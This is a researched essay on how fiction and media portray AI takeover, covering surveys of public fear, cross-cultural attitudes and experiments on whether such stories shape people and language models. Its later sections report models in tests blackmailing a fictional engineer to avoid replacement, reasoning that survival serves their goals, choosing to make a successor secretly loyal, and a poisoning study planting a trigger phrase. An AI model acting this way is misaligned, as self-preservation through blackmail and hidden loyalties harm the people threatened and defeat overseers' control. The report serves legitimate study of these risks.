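| Misinterpreting its instructions | 14.8% |
| Weighing harm to some against benefit to others | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% |
| Questionable judgement of risk | 11.3% |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% |
| Strategic advantage | 0.3% |

If the tags are roughly right, fictional machines go wrong more often the way HAL and Speedy do than by seeking power. But a language model both listed the stories from memory and classified the motives, so this is weak evidence.

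The paper mainly tested a real system, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the human labels on 79.4 per cent of the answers, and on 95.8 per cent with the best set of written rules. Sermanet and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, conclude that a broadly intelligent machine would have common sense and that the paperclip disaster is therefore unlikely. Pinker made a similar objection, and Bostrom's reply applies here too. Recognising the right answer to a familiar dilemma is also easier than acting on it when nobody is checking.

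### Newspaper coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot". They found over 8,000 paragraphs and paid three people per paragraph to rate its attitude from pessimistic to optimistic and mark any hopes or concerns from a list. One concern was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet.

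Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The researchers also trained a program to recognise this theme and found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

The rise depends on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years. The researchers counted a mention even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about 19 per cent of the labels were wrong. If the error rate were the same for lost control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. The count may also miss some takeovers, because readers could mark a harmful singularity, in which machines replace or kill people, as a separate concern.

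On later news coverage, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), who examined how outlets convey "AI anxiety" by presenting AI as opaque, autonomous and independent of human control. A newspaper can give this impression without predicting a takeover, for instance by writing that an algorithm rejected a loan application and leaving out the bank that chose to use it.

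### What the public fears

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the eight hopes and fears into statements and put them to a sample of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The table shows how many had heard each idea and how they reacted. The last three columns count only those who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
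|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The survey represented the idea of an uprising with the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Nearly half the sample was familiar with this idea, and almost a third thought it likely. But the statement doesn't mention rebellion or human deaths, and someone could agree with it while imagining a machine that only calculates faster, or one that stays obedient. The answers are therefore better evidence of expectations of superior machines than of fear of being ruled by them.

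The open answers better show what came to mind without prompting. Asked to explain AI to a friend, 7.7 per cent of respondents expressed anxiety instead of or alongside a definition, and one wrote that people might lose control of their lives if AI took over. A quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 respondents referred to fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

Other surveys have asked about extinction more directly, and the results depend heavily on the wording. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* cites an earlier British Science Association survey in which 36 per cent considered robots and AI a threat to the future of humanity. In the United States in spring 2023, 61 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, while 46 per cent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. YouGov's figure was 43 per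 cent in mid-2025. These surveys don't suggest a steady rise in fear of extinction, although AI improved greatly in those two years.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until scientists prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a restriction, so the wording of its questions deserves scrutiny. People might also want proof of safety for reasons other than fear of an AI takeover, as they do with medicines.

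GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, finds that Americans and Britons may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, but that results vary and many people have mixed feelings. Much of the concern is about work, and people can have it without believing that machines will rule. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports that one in five British adults expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest.

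### The claim that Asia is not afraid

Jan Krikke, a journalist who used to report from Japan, writes in an essay for Asia Times that Westerners dread a machine that escapes human control, whereas Asians usually regard AI as a tool or infrastructure. He blames this fear on science fiction from the 1980s, especially *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and on a Western idea of the mind. Since Descartes, he argues, Western philosophers have treated intelligence as something inside an individual. People who think this way assume that an intelligent machine will form goals, that goals imply a will, and that a will may lead to domination. In classical Chinese philosophy, he writes, intelligence depends on situations and relationships.

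Krikke cites no surveys and discusses no Asian stories. He also gets the ending of *WarGames* wrong, saying the computer treats mutual annihilation as the only winning move.

His criticism of anthropomorphism is sound but limited. He also accepts that present systems sometimes find deceptive strategies because these score higher, without wanting anything as a person does. Bostrom's argument requires only this kind of goal-seeking, so the history of Western philosophy doesn't refute it.

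Part of the contrast may come from which regions scholars have studied, since research on one region can't show that a fear is missing from others. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* covers the English-speaking West, particularly Britain. The eight ideas in *Scary Robots* also come from English-language Western works, and Cave and colleagues warn against applying their results to the rest of the world.

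### Machine revolts in Japanese and Chinese fiction

*R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1924, and Red Circle Authors' *The Uncanny Valley* says leading Japanese writers have written about robots ever since the word arrived that year. Some of their robots are friendly, including Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, but Tezuka also wrote about machines that rebel or rule. In his comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being called Michi discovers its origin and leads enslaved robots against humans. In the "Future" volume of *Phoenix*, which he began in 1967, computers govern the last human cities. Two of them disagree and go to war, and humanity dies out except for one man whom the phoenix has made immortal.

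In the 1973 television series *Casshan*, a robot designed to help restore a polluted planet decides that people are the problem and sets out to conquer them. Its reasoning is close to that of VIKI in the 2004 film *I, Robot*.

In Frant Gwo's very popular Chinese film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a space station's computer, MOSS, calculates that the Earth is doomed and prepares to abandon it so that a store of embryos can survive. An astronaut disobeys and burns the computer. In the 2023 sequel, MOSS says that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

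These stories show that fear of machine rule also appears outside Western fiction, but they can't show that it is equally common in Asia. Anyone who searches for machine revolts will find some, just as a search of American films for friendly robots would find R2-D2 and WALL-E. A fair comparison would select stories from each country by the same rule.

The counts and comparisons also don't show where the theme began. MOSS has a red camera eye much like HAL's, and Japanese writers knew Čapek's play. Even if the plot spread from Europe and America, it can still belong to the countries where people now tell it, as the detective story does.

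*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays edited by Cave and Dihal, allows for more variety than Krikke's two blocs. In one essay, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought places humans less firmly at the top of nature than much Western thought does, and is more at ease with constant change. People who hold that view may be less inclined to see a superior machine as a usurper. This is a plausible reason why attitudes might differ, but we can't infer what a person in Shanghai feels about AI today from a philosophical tradition.

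### Optimism across countries

Surveys do find large differences in general attitudes to AI. In a 25-country survey published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. An earlier Oxford Internet Institute analysis of interviews from 142 countries found that in 2019, 47 per cent of North Americans and 49 per cent of Latin Americans expected AI to do mostly harm over the next twenty years, compared with 11 per cent of East Asians.

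But attitudes differ within Asia. In 2022 Ipsos asked whether products that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 78 per cent agreed, in South Korea 62 per cent, and in Japan only 42 per cent, which was closer to the 35 per cent in the United States. In Mexico 65 per cent agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the Latin American answers of 2019. Ipsos used online panels, which in poorer countries reach mainly urban and educated people, and it asked about products people can buy now rather than effects over twenty years.

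Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to the question of control in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each respondent read about one imagined application, such as a system for managing a home or protecting wildlife, and described the AI they would ideally want.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
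|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted it to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted it to set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

All three groups wanted control over AI, and they differed modestly in how much. Group membership accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17 per cent for connection with AI. The groups differed more in what they would let an AI do. Just over half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, but few of the Americans did.

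Ge and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of the self. They say European Americans tend to think of a person as separate from the environment and in charge of it, while Chinese people tend to think of the two as influencing each other. In a pilot study, people chose between pictures of this relationship, and their choices matched that description. The Chinese respondents were also younger and more often male, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. They caution that their samples were small and their measures new.

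The African American results complicate a division between West and East. They fell between those of the other two groups on connection and autonomy but were close to the European Americans' on control. They also give little support to Cave's suggestion that people outside the privileged group might worry less about a superior machine, though the study asked participants to imagine systems such as a wildlife monitor with a will of its own, not a superintelligence.

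A preference for autonomy might mean that someone trusts AI, or that they have never considered a system able to overpower them. General optimism is also ambiguous. Someone who gives AI a 90 per cent chance of curing diseases and raising incomes and a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world could truthfully tell Ipsos that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and still be terrified of a takeover. Someone who expects only lost jobs and spam would sound more pessimistic, but might not fear domination at all.

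To compare fear of domination, researchers would have to ask people in each country how likely they think it is that AI will take control away from humans, and how bad they think that would be. Few cross-national surveys do this, so even if Krikke is right about optimism in much of Asia, he could be wrong about the fear. Some prominent Asian scientists share that fear. In July 2023 Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

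## Whether the stories influence researchers, the public and AI systems

Jan Krikke blames Western fear of AI partly on films such as *The Terminator*. Story counts and opinion surveys can't test that claim, because people who already fear AI may seek out such films.

Stories might also influence the researchers who build AI, and the AI systems themselves, which learn from collections of text that include fiction. The evidence about researchers comes mostly from memories and documents, which make it hard to establish that stories caused what researchers did. Experiments on the public and on AI systems can show cause, but each tests only a narrow version of the claim.

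### Borrowings between fiction and research

AI researchers have used fiction, as Turing did when he cited Butler, and have also contributed to it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In the novel, Arthur C. Clarke credits them with a way to generate neural networks automatically, which leads to HAL.

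Minsky also recalled that after Asimov's "Runaround" appeared in 1942, when he was 14, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. Eliezer Yudkowsky has traced his interest in the Singularity to a collection of Vinge's stories that he read as a teenager. But the passage he later quoted from it was Vinge's comment on how hard it is to write about minds greater than our own, not part of a story.

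In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He co-founded OpenAI the next year, but the book may not have been the reason. In June 2014, before it came out, he had already told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them. He mentioned *The Terminator* in the same interview. The film may have worried him, or he may have just used it to explain his worry quickly to viewers.

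Such statements show that a person met a story or an idea, but not that it changed what the person did. A boy who already likes machines will pick up robot stories, and a famous scientist looking back may remember the one that suits his career. If 80 per cent of AI researchers had read science fiction as teenagers, that would be little evidence of influence unless the share among chemists were lower. Even then, a taste for machines could explain both the reading and the career. A citation is even weaker evidence, because a researcher can add a well-known story to a finished argument.

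*What AI researchers read* reports a pilot study that interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. It identifies six areas in which literature plays a part: research topics, career choice, the formation of a community, communication with the public, ethical thinking and ideas about future societies. These categories are useful for a larger study, but twenty interviews without a comparison group can't show how strong any of the influences is.

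Literature can influence AI researchers even when it is not about robots. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that reading literature influenced Simon's life and work.

It is easier to show that researchers took a specific idea from fiction than that fiction influenced them more generally. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, cites an account of how novels such as *Neuromancer* prompted research questions about virtual reality, but it describes the evidence that science fiction affects real technology as mostly anecdotal. A researcher may take a device or a question from a novel without believing its plot, so even a proven borrowing doesn't show that fiction made anyone expect an AI takeover.

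### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics such as James O'Sullivan claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry about stories of superintelligence. Their opinions don't establish that this happens, but the claim can be tested.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The experiments tested whether the catastrophic headlines reduced concern about problems such as biased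 systems, as they should if people can worry about only so much at once.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But individuals can worry about two things at once more easily than institutions can attend to both, and an experiment on individual readers doesn't test how editors, legislators or charities divide their time and money. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

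Warnings of extinction may also be less useful to campaigners than critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Most of them work for advocacy or campaign organisations, so they have practical experience of the problem but also an interest in the answer.

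### Experiments with menacing and friendly machines

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the influence of science fiction itself, rather than of headlines, and described the results on the website Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They called the weapons "killer robots" in some versions of the question. They asked half the sample first about science fiction films and series they had seen and then about the weapons, and asked the other half in the reverse order.

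Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. The researchers didn't control how much science fiction people had seen, so the link with viewing may reflect the kind of person who watches it. The effect of this reminder is better evidence of causation, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Few respondents mentioned fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words.

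For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and randomly varied the text and pictures they saw. The text described AI as a source of progress, as a danger that "could spell the end of humanity", as both or as neither. The pictures showed film villains (the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Marvel's Ultron), real virtual assistants or real personal robots, and some participants saw no pictures. Participants then said whether they supported developing, funding and banning AI, and their answers gave a score from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

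The pictures alone made no significant difference. With about 480 people in each picture group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely. The text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one, but neither differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read neither.

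Pictures and text did have a small combined effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text appeared with pictures of virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening text appeared with pictures of Skynet and Ultron. This half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. The result suggests that a picture of a menacing robot can reinforce an argument against AI but has little effect without one.

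A null result here also can't rule out that the Terminator films changed public opinion in the 1980s. Most people in the comparison groups had known about the Terminator for decades, so any such change would already be present in every group before anyone was shown another picture.

Appel and colleagues tested a stronger treatment, a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 people, mostly women in their early twenties, to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, or a comedy about a supposed time traveller. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot is. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

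Only the film was randomly assigned, however, so the later links in that sequence are correlations. The sample was also very small, and the robot was friendly. The study is some evidence that a sympathetic film can prepare people to accept robots, but it doesn't show what a film about extermination would do.

Fiction may affect what people are prepared to do about a danger as well as how likely they think it is. Jones and Paris, in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical action, especially violence. Their work isn't specific to AI, but it suggests that a story could affect people even if it doesn't change their opinions about robots.

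### Films as material for the imagination

People can also use a film to describe a future they don't expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied technical subjects. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

The students described bad futures easily, often by referring to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film's title as shorthand for a whole scenario. They described good futures in less detail, mentioning better healthcare and education. Most students didn't treat the films as predictions, but some thought that milder versions of the problems in them might be real.

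Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people lack stories on which to model a good future. This is plausible, since even students who disliked science fiction used its images. But interviews can't show that films are the reason people find a good future harder to describe than a disaster. A disaster is full of events, while a good future may consist largely of things not going wrong, which might be hard to describe even without Hollywood's robot films.

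### How a language model could learn a role

A language model can learn from stories in a more literal way. In the long first stage of its training, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in novels, film summaries, news, research papers and much else. In the next stage, called post-training, they train it to act as a helpful assistant.

Suppose someone gives a model fresh from pretraining a scene in which a company is about to replace its AI system. The model will continue the scene as similar texts usually do. If the machines in those texts tend to fight for survival, the model will tend to make this one fight too. If the model controls an email account, the threat it writes is a real email. The model doesn't need to want anything to do this, because it is continuing a pattern.

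The researcher Alex Turner discussed this possibility in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers intend. The worry applies to warnings as well as fiction, because explaining how an AI might deceive its makers involves describing such deception.

### Training models on good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from the beginning on different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it far smaller than the leading systems. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The four main versions were:

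- a model trained on ordinary web text;
- a model trained on the same text without most discussion of AI, including hostile machines such as HAL 9000;
- a model trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action;
- a model trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

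Other versions received the artificial documents only in the last 9 per cent of this training.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The harmful answer always offered something, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with many different goals. Tice and colleagues wrote artificial documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would extend to new situations.

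The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer. The last column gives the results after post-training, when the model also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Situations in the added documents | New situations | Situations in the added documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
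| Harmful AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Harmful AI added late | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 6% | 4% | 14% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to new situations and survived post-training. The bad examples had a weaker and stranger effect. The model trained throughout on examples of harmful AI chose the harmful answer 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce about the same result, so this is not evidence of a consistent preference for harm. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train away. When the same kind of document came late in training, however, the damage was greater and much of it lasted.

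The experiment is strong evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers such questions. It is weaker evidence about how a model acts, because choosing between two answers is much simpler than carrying out a plan. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also left out reinforcement learning, a method companies now use heavily, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results.

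The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and safety research along with stories about evil robots, and the artificial documents included research papers and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction.

A smaller experiment in the same study tested positive stories separately. One collection rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another told of a virtuous being in many times and places. Both helped much less than the documents about specific dangerous choices. Tice and colleagues offer several explanations: the documents about dangerous choices closely resembled the test, novels spend many words on scenery and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

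### Blackmail by Claude

Anthropic has tested similar ideas on much larger models. In 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

In May 2026 the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more tentative. It says the model most likely learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. The paper suggests that safety training relied too heavily on ordinary chat, so when the model had to act on its own in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

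One of their tests supports this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and the model kept more of its earlier behaviour when it played other characters.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories, written by a language model, in which an AI follows Anthropic's principles for Claude. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger set of stories and documents about those principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' poor results with stories. Anthropic's models were larger, and many of its stories explained the character's reasons. Either difference might explain the conflict.

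The success of good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Spectacles correct short sight, but a lack of spectacles doesn't cause it. Conversations in which Claude advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked at least as well as stories, with much less text. Showing the model refusals in similar scenarios reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that included good reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.

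The model's written reasoning suggests another possible cause. In one scenario its task was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so if the company shut it down, so it should use the engineer's affair against him. Omohundro and Bostrom made the same argument, that survival is a means to other goals. The model might have copied it from a story or an essay, or worked it out from the situation. Anthropic's 2025 study also found that Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real. This is some evidence against the idea that it thought it was writing drama, but it isn't conclusive, because a character in a drama also believes that the danger is real.

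To separate these causes, researchers could remove only fiction from one model's training text and only safety research from another's, then give both the blackmail scenario. If fiction is a cause, the first model should choose blackmail less often than a model trained on everything.

Fiction is also unlikely to explain every kind of failure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seem to have done so to find out how a test was scored. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

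### What authors could do

These results give writers little reason to stop writing about hostile machines. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one four-millionth of the text that Tice and colleagues used for each model. To change a model's behaviour, they added documents equivalent to about 42,000 such novels. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because reviews, summaries and jokes repeat it. Small amounts of text can also matter in special cases. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could train a model to produce nonsense whenever its input contained a certain phrase, though a hidden reaction of this kind is very different from a general tendency to rebel.

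Developers are in a much better position to act, because they choose the training text and can add good examples late in training. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding such examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by a few percentage points on average. Removing the dark stories helped less than adding good examples. A wider ban on those stories would also deprive people of warnings, including those in Bostrom's book.

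The experiments on audiences don't support self-censorship either, since menacing images had little effect by themselves. The case for writing more stories in which things go well is stronger, because the students in Budapest had so few to draw on. But nobody has shown that such stories would change what people expect or do.

Some kinds of story about well-behaved AI may influence AI systems more than others. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and Anthropic had more success when its examples included the reasons. An author who wanted to imitate these texts would give the machine a motive and an opportunity to deceive people, then show why it doesn't.
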